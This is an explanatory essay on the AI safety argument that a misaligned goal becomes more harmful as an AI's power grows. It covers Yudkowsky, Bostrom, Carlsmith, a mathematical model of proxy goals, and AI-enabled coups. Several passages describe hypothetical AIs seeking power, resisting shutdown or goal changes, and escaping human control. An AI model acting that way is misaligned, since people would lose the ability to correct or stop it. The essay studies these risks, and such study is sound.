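# The argument that misaligned goals become more dangerous as an agent's power grows

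## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument that misaligned goals become more dangerous as an agent's power grows belongs to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. An agent here means anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a company or an AI system that carries out plans. The argument starts from the fact that a person with bad aims can do only limited damage, because they have one body and one lifetime and need willing helpers for anything on a large scale. Proponents claim that an AI far more capable than any human might have no comparable limit, because it could improve its own abilities and control technology that reshapes the physical world.

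Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent cannot do more harm than its power allows.
2. Human power has limits.
3. An AI could gain far more power than humans have.
4. A misaligned goal would give the AI reason to use that power in ways that harm people.
5. No one else could stop it.

Conclusion: the limit that has contained human wrongdoing would not contain such an AI.

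An agent can't do more harm than its power allows, which is close to true by definition. The limit on harm is the most damage the agent could do if it used all its power badly, and the harm it actually does lies somewhere between nothing and that limit. Greater power raises the limit but does not by itself move the agent closer to it. Surgeons, for example, could kill more easily than most people can, but they almost never do. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the writer most closely associated with the argument, warned against skipping this step in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what an AI would want to do from what it could do.

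The claim that no one could stop the AI overlaps with the claim that it could gain great power, because power, as the next part defines it, already means power against resistance. The two should still be stated separately, because an AI might be stronger than any single government but weaker than all of them together, or weaker than governments that have other AIs on their side. The two claims also tend to be true or false together, since an AI that gained power quickly would leave others less time to respond. Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent will therefore give the wrong answer.

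### Power, ability, misaligned goals and superintelligence

An agent's power is what it can bring about despite resistance, given its abilities, resources, access and helpers. A landlord can remove a tenant who refuses to leave, because courts and bailiffs will help. Without that help, the landlord would have less power, with only their own strength and perhaps a key to the property.

Ability is what an agent can work out or do well, whatever resources it holds, and it is one of several sources of power. A weather forecaster may know exactly where a storm will land but have no way to turn it. A critic of the argument uses a similar example in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*: a weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that cannot, but the extra accuracy does not let it control the weather. The point is sound as far as it goes, so a proponent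 has to explain how an AI would turn ability into power. Power can also grow without superhuman ability. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes one route to an AI victory that requires only roughly human-level AIs whose numbers and resources quickly come to rival those of human civilization.

A misaligned goal is one whose full pursuit would conflict with what people want or need, whether or not the agent bears them any malice. Suppose a gardener cares only about keeping his lawn green and waters it all through a drought. He bears his neighbours no ill will, but they need the water too. His garden hose only lowers the pressure next door, but if he controlled the reservoir, the same goal could lead him to leave the town without water. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described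 a similar danger from AI, which may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. They considered this more plausible than a "robot rebellion" in which machines come to resent their low status, which they dismissed as science fiction.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would give better advice on a leaking roof, a contested will or a puzzling rash than the best roofer, lawyer or doctor could. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would have to excel. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was too narrow. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which achieve things that no individual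 could but are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

### What "no limit" means, and what it leaves open

Saying that there is "no limit" on the harm an AI could do means that no limit would take effect short of human extinction, though the AI would still be subject to physical law. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* makes the relevant distinction, separating personal, local and "endurable" global hazards from threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Every human crime so far belongs to the first group, in the sense that humanity survived it.

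The limit can also disappear gradually. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. An AI could therefore be more capable than any human criminal but still far from able to end humanity. The conclusion stated above concerns the extreme case.

It is also a conclusion about possible harm. The claim that the old limit would not contain such an AI leaves open whether anyone will build one, and whether its goals would be misaligned. Yudkowsky has defended both the possibility and the likelihood, and readers can easily confuse the two. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) compared planning safe AI to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected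 traffic, mostly heavy trucks. He argued that designers should likewise assume an AI with enormous power, because one that stays safe under that assumption should also stay safe with less. In 2008 he called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", useful because it exposes broken designs. Someone can accept that advice and still think the scenario improbable, but in both works Yudkowsky called very rapid gains in AI ability the most likely course of events. He added in the later one that he could not perform a precise calculation from a confirmed theory.

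People disagree about how much follows from possibility alone. In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that planners should weigh stakes as well as probabilities. He compared an AI that runs traffic control, where a few million lives depend on it, with an AI that controls molecular manufacturing and could affect billions. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed use of programmable molecular machines to build products to atomic precision. On strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic controller, since a thousandth of several billion is several million. He did not endorse applying the arithmetic this strictly.

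A writer for Econlib (2016), answering a later numbered version of Yudkowsky's case, objected that a "possibility" exists in every scenario and asked for an unconditional probability with a time frame. He also wanted to replace the premise that AI is "not automatically nice" with one he found plausible, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. The objection about probability has force, because if the chance in Yudkowsky's comparison were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the traffic controller would matter far more, unless one also counted all the generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom's 2003 paper only partly meets the request for a probability. He saw no good ground for assigning a negligible probability to superintelligence being created within the lifetime of some people then alive, but he was estimating the chance that it would arrive,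 not that it would cause harm.

### How the argument developed

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) supplied the physical side of the argument, adding a reason to think that control over matter could one day be fast and cheap, whoever held it. The book introduced a wide readership to molecular manufacturing and to replicators, machines that build copies of themselves, and gave figures for how fast replicators might multiply. According to notes of a conversation with Drexler published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), the book aimed to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in the future and what does not.

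Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* considered an AI that has both goals of its own and molecular manufacturing. One of its tables contrasted two pictures of the future. In the first, artificial minds work within the world economy and the existing balance of power, and an AI has to cooperate with humans to succeed and survive, whatever it ultimately wants. In the second, an AI has its own molecular manufacturing and is so much more powerful than humans that no one can count on it having a reason to bargain. Most of the later debate about the argument is over which picture is more accurate.

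Bostrom's 2003 paper put the pieces of the argument into a compact philosophical form and added the pairing of unrivalled power with a goal that the AI's makers had got wrong. He expected the first superintelligence to develop mature molecular manufacturing and, with it, weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He wrote that it would "quite possibly" be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to interfere with its main goal. That goal could be completely arbitrary. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, although no one, including the programmers, intends any harm.

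Yudkowsky gave the fullest early statement in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described three ways people picture a very capable AI. The first is as a human genius who files patents and makes money on the stock market. The second is as a civilization centuries ahead in technology. The third is as a mind so far beyond ours that the gap resembles the one between humans and wolves, which cannot understand what a gun is. He conceded that if the first picture is right, a hostile AI is not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius. The claim that an AI could gain far more power than humans therefore depends on rejecting that picture. He also coined "rapid infrastructure" for any means of changing the physical world on a large scale in a short time, with molecular manufacturing as his leading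 example.

Yudkowsky contrasts local and global damage in the same chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he discusses strategy. Some plans for reducing risk need everyone to cooperate, some need a majority, and some need only a small group with enough talent and money. For a majority to be enough, he argues, a majority of safe AIs would have to be able to protect humanity from a few unsafe ones, and the first AI would have to be unable to do catastrophic damage by itself. Laws that penalise researchers whose AIs cause damage, for example, might then suffice, because most AIs would be safe even though some mistakes would get through. He compares this with human civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, in which most people cooperate and "defectors can do damage but not global catastrophic damage".

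In context, the remark describes a condition under which ordinary social defences work, not human beings in every period. By adding the qualification about weapons, Yudkowsky conceded that technology had already begun to loosen the limit on how much harm humans could do before anyone built a powerful AI. He added that a majority strategy fails if a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and that for AI this is a fact of nature that no one gets to decide, like the speed of light. He thought the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence might well be such a defector, and he discussed this possibility as the first-mover effect.

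Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, brought the argument to machine ethics, the academic study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically. They noted that researchers in that field typically considered agents that are less capable than humans, that people design step by step, and that operate within human society. Four assumptions follow from that setting: the agent cannot alter its own design, humans remain more powerful than it, developers can test it in conditions like those of its eventual use, and they can supervise its gradual improvement. Shulman and his co-authors accepted that these assumptions fit the near future well, but argued that they need not hold for agents at or above human level. The assumption about power is the most relevant to the argument here. While humans are stronger, an agent has reason to cooperate whatever its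 goals, because it benefits from cooperating and is punished for defecting. Once it can enforce its own preferences, it has to value what humanity wants as an end in itself.

Drexler later moved some way from the early picture. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people first reasoned about advanced AI by extrapolating from human thinking, when AI was still rudimentary, and that the systems built since then were a better guide to how superintelligence is likely to emerge.

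The most recent full statement is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares. It asserts that an AI would escape every limit, whereas earlier versions mostly said that it could. It argues that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that humans would not come close to winning the resulting contest. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book illustrates this with an engineered virus and stresses that this scenario is only one of many, so the case no longer relies on molecular manufacturing as heavily as it did in 2008. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic essay on the website GreaterWrong, specifies that the title's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques under anything like present conditions, and suggests adding "probably" before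 "dies".

A less sympathetic review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis unproven and named three questions that the book leaves open. Two of them, how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, match premises above. The third, what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, is not a separate premise, but it bears on the claim that no one could stop such an AI. People might use those years to learn from weaker systems and prepare defences, or they might make the world easier for an AI to take over.

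## What limits the harm a person can do

The argument assumes that human power has limits, and it depends on where those limits come from. If people do limited harm because their bodies are weak, an AI that controlled strong machines would escape the limit, but if it is because other people resist them or refuse to help them, an AI would have to overcome those other people too.

### Six limits and how they work

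A person can be in only one place at a time. A gunman attacking one town cannot attack another, and his attack ends once the police arrest him. Even someone with a very powerful weapon is limited in this way. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world in which an average person could easily make a hydrogen bomb. Building hundreds of them and getting them to hundreds of cities without being caught would still be very hard. An AI is a program, so many copies of it can run at once. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) a "powerful AI" that could run as millions of copies, because its developers could reuse the computers that trained it.

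A person's lifespan also limits the harm they can do. They have perhaps fifty or sixty adult years to carry out a plan, and then have to leave it to successors with their own aims. Stalin's successors, for example, denounced him within three years of his death. A program does not age, and it could pursue the same goal for as long as it or someone else kept its hardware running.

People think and learn slowly. A student needs years to become a molecular biologist, and that expertise can't be copied into another person, so the next student needs years too. The powerful AI Amodei describes would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world might slow it down. A bacterial culture, for example, doesn't grow faster when the experimenter thinks faster.

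People also cannot redesign their own minds. They can study, practise and use calculators, but they cannot enlarge their memories at will or delete a bias. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that computers can examine and improve themselves, and avoid biases that humans inherit from their ancestors. Working in groups makes up for only part of the difference, since ten people do not think ten times as well as one. Being unable to redesign their minds probably restrains people's cruelty too. Yampolskiy and Fox count ethical dispositions among the structures that evolution left in the human brain, and someone who wanted to be free of pity or guilt could not simply remove them.

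Anyone who wants to do more than they could alone needs helpers, who may refuse, desert or go to the police. Amodei argues that current autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Getting every helper to comply becomes harder as their number grows. If each of *n* helpers refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is 5%, ten helpers will all comply about 60% of the time, but a hundred will do so less than 1% of the time. Real helpers are not independent, because leaders choose people they expect to be loyal and people tend to do what those around them do. A ruler can also replace someone who refuses, but a single refusal may be enough to end a plot that needs secrecy.

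Finally, people can be punished by others of similar strength. A few ordinary adults can overpower almost anyone, and even the strongest person has to sleep. Most people therefore have reason to obey the law even if they disagree with it. Shulman and his co-authors pointed out that an AI far stronger than humans would lack that reason. Threats also fail against people who are willing to die, so others have to stop their attacks before they happen.

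Organisations help people get round several of these limits. An army can act in many places, outlive its generals and divide up work that no one person could learn. But each task also gives someone else a chance to refuse, so a person who wants to do great harm has to depend more on others.

### What individuals, groups and states have done

If this account is right, the largest death tolls should come from efforts involving many people. The best-known attacks by individuals are consistent with this. Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses Breivik's attack as an example of a crime that causes grief and may change laws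 and policing but does not threaten humanity.

| Case | Who carried it out | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski's bombs, 1978–1995 | One person | 3 |
| Attacks in Norway, 2011 | One person | 77 |
| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | Members of a cult | 14 |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | 19 hijackers, with al-Qaeda's support | Nearly 3,000 |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | Officials, soldiers, militias and many civilians | At least 500,000 |
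| Second World War, 1939–1945 | States with armies of millions | More than 50 million |

These cases are notorious rather than representative, so they show roughly how much harm each kind of attacker has managed, but not how much is typical. A group also does not always kill more people than an individual, since the cult in Tokyo killed fewer people than Breivik did alone.

The Rwandan genocide shows that organisation can greatly increase the harm people do, even without new technology. Many of the killers had only machetes and clubs, which people have had for thousands of years, but they killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. One person with a machete could not have killed nearly that many in a lifetime. The killers could because a great many people took part, and officials and militia leaders had organised them.

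A lone attacker can sometimes do more harm by misusing what other people have built. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing the other 149 people on board. Thousands of people had helped to design, build and run the aircraft, and none of them meant to help him. In the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, a few people used the work of many on a much larger scale. The crew of one bomber killed tens of thousands of people with a bomb built by the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023).

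A single person can cause millions of deaths, as when a dictator starts a war or orders a genocide, if one counts everything done on the dictator's orders. But nearly all of a dictator's power comes from helpers, and the dictator loses it when they stop obeying. The record therefore supports the claim that individuals acting alone have done limited harm, but not the stronger claim that human beings in general can do only limited harm.

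### A group whose intentions exceeded its ability

In the 1980s and 1990s, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly all humans, as Nielsen notes. It obtained the nerve gas sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and injured hundreds more. About 5.7 billion people were alive at the time, so the cult killed roughly one person for every 400 million it might have wished to kill.

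Bostrom writes that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Neither conscience nor fear of punishment stopped them from seeking these weapons. Aum had willing members and some skill, but Amodei argues that making or obtaining a contagious biological agent was beyond even groups like it. A group that wants to kill as many people as it can is limited mainly by its ability, at least until the police find the group.

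The case can also be read as reassuring. A determined group with money and trained scientists fell far short of its aims, which suggests that mass killing is harder in practice than in theory. But that difficulty may not last. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today than in Aum's time, though he does not measure how much easier. One group's failure also doesn't show that the next will fail, since it may be more competent or luckier.

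### How large the worst wars can get

Wars between states are among the deadliest things people have organised, and their sizes vary enormously. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of conflict, examines them in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The number of battle deaths per war roughly follows a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. In its simplest form, the share of wars with at least *x* deaths is

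P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−a), for x ≥ m,

where *m* is the size of the smallest war that the pattern covers and *a* sets how quickly large wars become rarer. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that *a* is one half. Wars with at least a million deaths would then be a tenth as common as wars with at least ten thousand, and wars with at least a hundred million would be a tenth as common again. Human height is quite different. No adult is even twice as tall as the average, let alone a hundred times as tall.

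When sizes follow a power law, the worst case so far is a poor guide to the worst case possible. Someone who had studied every war before 1914 would have badly underestimated the wars of the next forty years. Clauset explains that averages of such data can drift for long periods and look like a trend, even when the underlying process has not changed. Several decades without a very large war might therefore mean that the world has become more peaceful, or might be chance.

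The formula has no upper limit, but the number of people in the world is finite, so the pattern has to break down somewhere below the extinction of humanity. Researchers cannot tell from past wars where that point is. Clauset counts absolute deaths and treats the whole world as one system, whereas other researchers sometimes divide deaths by the population at the time. The share of people killed is the better measure of how close a war comes to ending humanity, since a million deaths would bring a small population much closer to extinction than a large one.

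Nuclear weapons have already raised the limit on the harm a person can do far above any harm done so far. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilization. Their leaders had the power to do enormous harm but held back for reasons such as fear of retaliation, and some scholars think luck also played a large part.

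### Technology that needs fewer people

Nuclear weapons still require a state, or something close to one. Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that later technologies would not. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activities. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, so that individuals and small groups could use them to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

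Joy thought these technologies were different mainly because their products could copy themselves. An engineered organism or a self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Having only one body therefore limits an attacker much less, because what they release can spread to places they never visit. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

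More than twenty-five years later, no individual has used these technologies to kill on that scale. Amodei shares Joy's concern but accepts that making a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, although advances in molecular biology have lowered the barrier. Joy was right that knowledge would come to matter more, but he was too quick to treat it as sufficient, since acting on it still takes skill, materials and patience.

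Bostrom's paper turns the worry into a general hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but none so far has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

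- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of what they do.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

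He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers catastrophes well short of extinction.

The danger from individuals depends both on how easy an attack is and on how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction. If they could instead use the same effort to release a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. He also imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, although no single attacker could destroy civilization.

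If *N* people are able to carry out an attack and a fraction *p* of them would choose to, the expected number of attackers is *N* × *p*. Suppose one person in a million would choose to. With a thousand able people, the chance of even one attacker is about one in a thousand, but with a hundred million there would be about a hundred attackers. On this view, humanity has been safe from its most destructive members largely because few people have had the means to carry out an attack.

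Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that even without stronger policing or world government, people are extremely unlikely ever to find technologies that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He treats the two as ends of a range.

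He also argues that the laws of physics alone do not settle the question. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how much immunity people already have. But he thinks a lack of known dangers is weak evidence of safety. He illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would find the idea implausible until they learned enough chemistry to start one, which could then burn across the planet. The example shows that such a world is possible, but gives no reason to think that Earth is one.

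### Motive and ability

The arithmetic above assumed that people able to carry out an attack are as likely as anyone else to want to. Amodei thinks they are less likely. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and so a great deal to lose. The slowness of human learning therefore protects people by keeping the number of experts small and by tending to exclude those too unstable or angry to finish the training. Amodei gives two exceptions, Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks.

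Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed person the ability of an expert without the years of training. The number of attackers could then grow faster than the number of people able to attack. Suppose that 10,000 experts can make a weapon today and that one in ten million of them would use it. Suppose also that AI would extend this ability to 100 million people, of whom one in a million would use it. The number of able people would grow 10,000-fold, but the expected number of attackers would grow 100,000-fold, from 0.001 to 100. These figures are invented, but attackers would increase faster than able people whenever the newly able are more willing to attack than the experts.

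Sceptics said in 2023 that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Amodei replies that some key steps and much practical know-how were never available that way, and that by the end of that year AI models already offered more than a search engine for some steps. Sceptics then said that models could not help with the whole process. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is a company's tentative estimate about its own products, and if the likelihood was very small to begin with, it would still be small after tripling.

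Another objection is that society can block such weapons by means unrelated to AI, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders. Amodei supports this requirement but says it is not yet in place. He cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is about motive. People who want to kill may not want to use a disease, since it could infect them, cannot easily single out particular victims and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work might also take months, and many disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers have shown that they will prepare for a long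 time. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years. His reply is a convincing reason for precautions, but it does not show how likely an attack is, because nobody knows how many people have both the wish and the patience to carry one out.

### Replacing the helpers

Seizing or keeping control of a country depends even more on other people, because soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep working for the new rulers. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could do the work of these helpers, so that a small group could take power without persuading many people to take part. A general who controls armed drones could use them to fire on a crowd even if soldiers would refuse to do so.

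Amodei also warns against having too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people might operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He expects AI to weaken resistance outside the armed forces too, because a government could use it to search billions of conversations, identify dissenters and act before they organise. He worries that even in democracies, tools that need so few operators could let leaders get round the safeguards that keep soldiers and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens.

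How soon this could happen depends on how much of the work machines can do. Amodei notes that the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. A new regime would also need people to repair its equipment and keep the electricity on, who could strike. But a plotter might only need to replace the soldiers and police whose refusal would make the attempt fail, and then frighten the others into working.

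A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If its goals were misaligned, it could then take power for itself. The plotters would still depend on helpers, but the helpers would be AI systems, whose loyalty might be harder to judge. This dependence could also protect everyone else, since developers might train AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup.

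### Whether the limit is physical

Would-be attackers have lacked the right material, the skill to use it and enough people willing to help, and police and armies have opposed them. People sometimes sum up the human side of the argument by saying that physical capability bounds the harm a bad person can do, but this is misleading if it means bodily strength. Kaczynski would hardly have killed more people if he had been twice as strong, and Stalin's power did not depend on his physical strength. Energy is not the obstacle either. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion is about what $50,000 would buy in wholesale electricity.

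The statement is accurate if physical capability includes tools and other people's labour, but it then amounts to the argument's first premise, which holds for AI as well as for people. Nielsen concludes that the fundamental issue is how much power an AI would give its user or itself. An obedient AI working for a group like Aum Shinrikyo could be as dangerous as one that had escaped human control.

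An AI would escape some of the six human limits by being software, which can be copied, run fast and last a long time, although it still needs hardware. But at first it would depend on helpers, and people could stop it. People would own the buildings that housed its computers, supply the electricity and carry out the repairs. To escape these limits, it would have to gain power it did not start with, either by winning people's help or by acquiring machines that made their help unnecessary.

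## How a flawed goal does more damage as power grows

An AI that had escaped the limits on human power would still need a reason to do harm. According to the argument, a misaligned goal would be reason enough, as wanting a green lawn was for the gardener with the reservoir. A goal can be misaligned simply because it leaves something out. In the Greek story, King Midas wanted to eat as well as to be rich, but he wished only for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and he starved.

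*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the designers of AI systems to Midas. Designers often cannot specify everything they want, so they give the system a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in that leaves some of it out. For example, the owners of a video site can easily count clicks but would struggle to measure whether viewers thought their time was well spent.

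An AI that pursues a flawed goal may be perfectly competent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates failures of competence from problems with a system's objectives. He compares the first to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to one who steals from the company. A more capable employee would probably give a better presentation, but would also be harder to catch stealing.

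### Why a goal that leaves something out eventually does harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model, a state of the world, *s*, consists of *L* attributes, and people's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. A robot receives a goal that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. It then changes the world step by step until its score on that goal is as close as it can get to the highest possible. In the basic version, people can act only through the robot and never revise its goal.

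If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

People might barely notice such a loss, so this does not show that they end up worse off. A further theorem gives two conditions under which they do. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad (formally, for every level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact). The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. When both hold, pursuing any fixed goal that omits something eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start. How much worse depends on how far the omitted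 attribute can fall, and if it can fall without limit, so can utility.

The conditions hold when trade-offs that are worthwhile at first stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with "sensitivity", the utility people gain from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it. Given some technical assumptions, the theorem applies if sensitivity falls towards zero as people get more of an attribute. For example, a hungry person gains a great deal from a first loaf of bread and almost nothing from a fiftieth.

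"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends posts to users. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the goal because those are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

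The theorems describe what eventually happens when an agent can keep raising its score until it reaches the best possible one. A weak agent would stop much earlier, perhaps while it was still doing good. Greater power lets an agent raise its score further, even if its goal never changes.

### A worked example

Suppose that people live on 100 units of a resource, and that an agent with power *p* converts *p* of them into a product. People value both the product and the resource they have left, and their welfare is

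welfare = ln(1 + p) + 2 ln(100 − p).

The agent's goal counts only the product, so it always converts as many units as it can.

| Units converted (*p*) | Units left for people | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.21 |
| 10 | 90 | 11.40 |
| 33 | 67 | 11.94 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.12 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | About 0 |

Welfare peaks when *p* is about 33. It drops below its starting level when *p* is between 89 and 90, and above that people would have been better off without the agent.

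The reversal comes from diminishing returns. The first unit of product adds 0.69 to welfare, while losing one of 100 units of resource subtracts only 0.02. The ninetieth unit of product adds 0.01, but by then people have so little of the resource that losing another unit subtracts 0.19. If each unit of product and each unit of resource were always worth the same amount, the agent would either help people at every level of power or harm them at every level.

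The total is also fixed, so the agent can make more of the product only by taking the resource from people. If it could use something people did not need, such as sand from an empty desert, more power would do no harm. And because the goal gives no weight to the resource, the agent has no reason to stop at 33.

The size of the disaster depends on the logarithm, which falls without limit as the remaining resource approaches zero, and no amount of the product can make up for that. If welfare were √p + 2√(100 − p) instead, it would start at 20, peak at about 22.4 and fall to 10 when the agent had taken everything. People would be much worse off but not ruined. A flawed goal therefore becomes catastrophic only if it omits something people can't do without, such as food.

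The example also shows why early success is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the agent starts with a power of 1 and its power doubles every year. After six years it converts 64 units and welfare is 11.34, higher than the 11.24 reached after three years, when the agent converted only 8. People comparing the two years might conclude that the agent was still doing well, even though one more doubling would let it take everything.

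Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any improvement in its score is also an improvement for people. But designers would then have to protect many attributes that they had failed to include in the goal. They could instead let people revise the goal at regular intervals. Someone who could stop the agent in the example at 33 units would get the best possible result.

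This second remedy works in the model as long as the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or prevent them from changing its goal. A powerful agent could break the last two conditions, because it could act faster than people and might be strong enough to resist them.

### Passive and active damage

The agent in the example does whatever its power allows but never tries to get more. Carlsmith thinks an agent that does try is dangerous in a different way, because it can anticipate how people will try to contain it. He calls the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't change course in response to the clean-up crew's plans.

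He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one. People in the other town might freeze, but the damage stays within the grid and engineers can correct the fault. If the AI also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped the engineers from removing it, the harm could spread much further. The most harm such an agent could do depends on how much power it could gain.

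The same goal can cause both kinds of damage. In the worked example, an agent that starts with a power of 10 and stays there leaves people better off than they were without it, but one that starts at the same level and uses its product to acquire more power will eventually ruin them.

### Why an agent might seek power

The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro made the case in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Consider an AI whose only goal is to discover new antibiotics. It will discover none if someone switches it off, and probably none if someone gives it a different goal. It will discover more if it becomes better at chemistry, has better instruments and controls more laboratories. Much the same would be true of an AI whose goal was to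 prove theorems or win lawsuits. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom lists five such means: survival, unchanged goals, greater ability, better technology and more resources.

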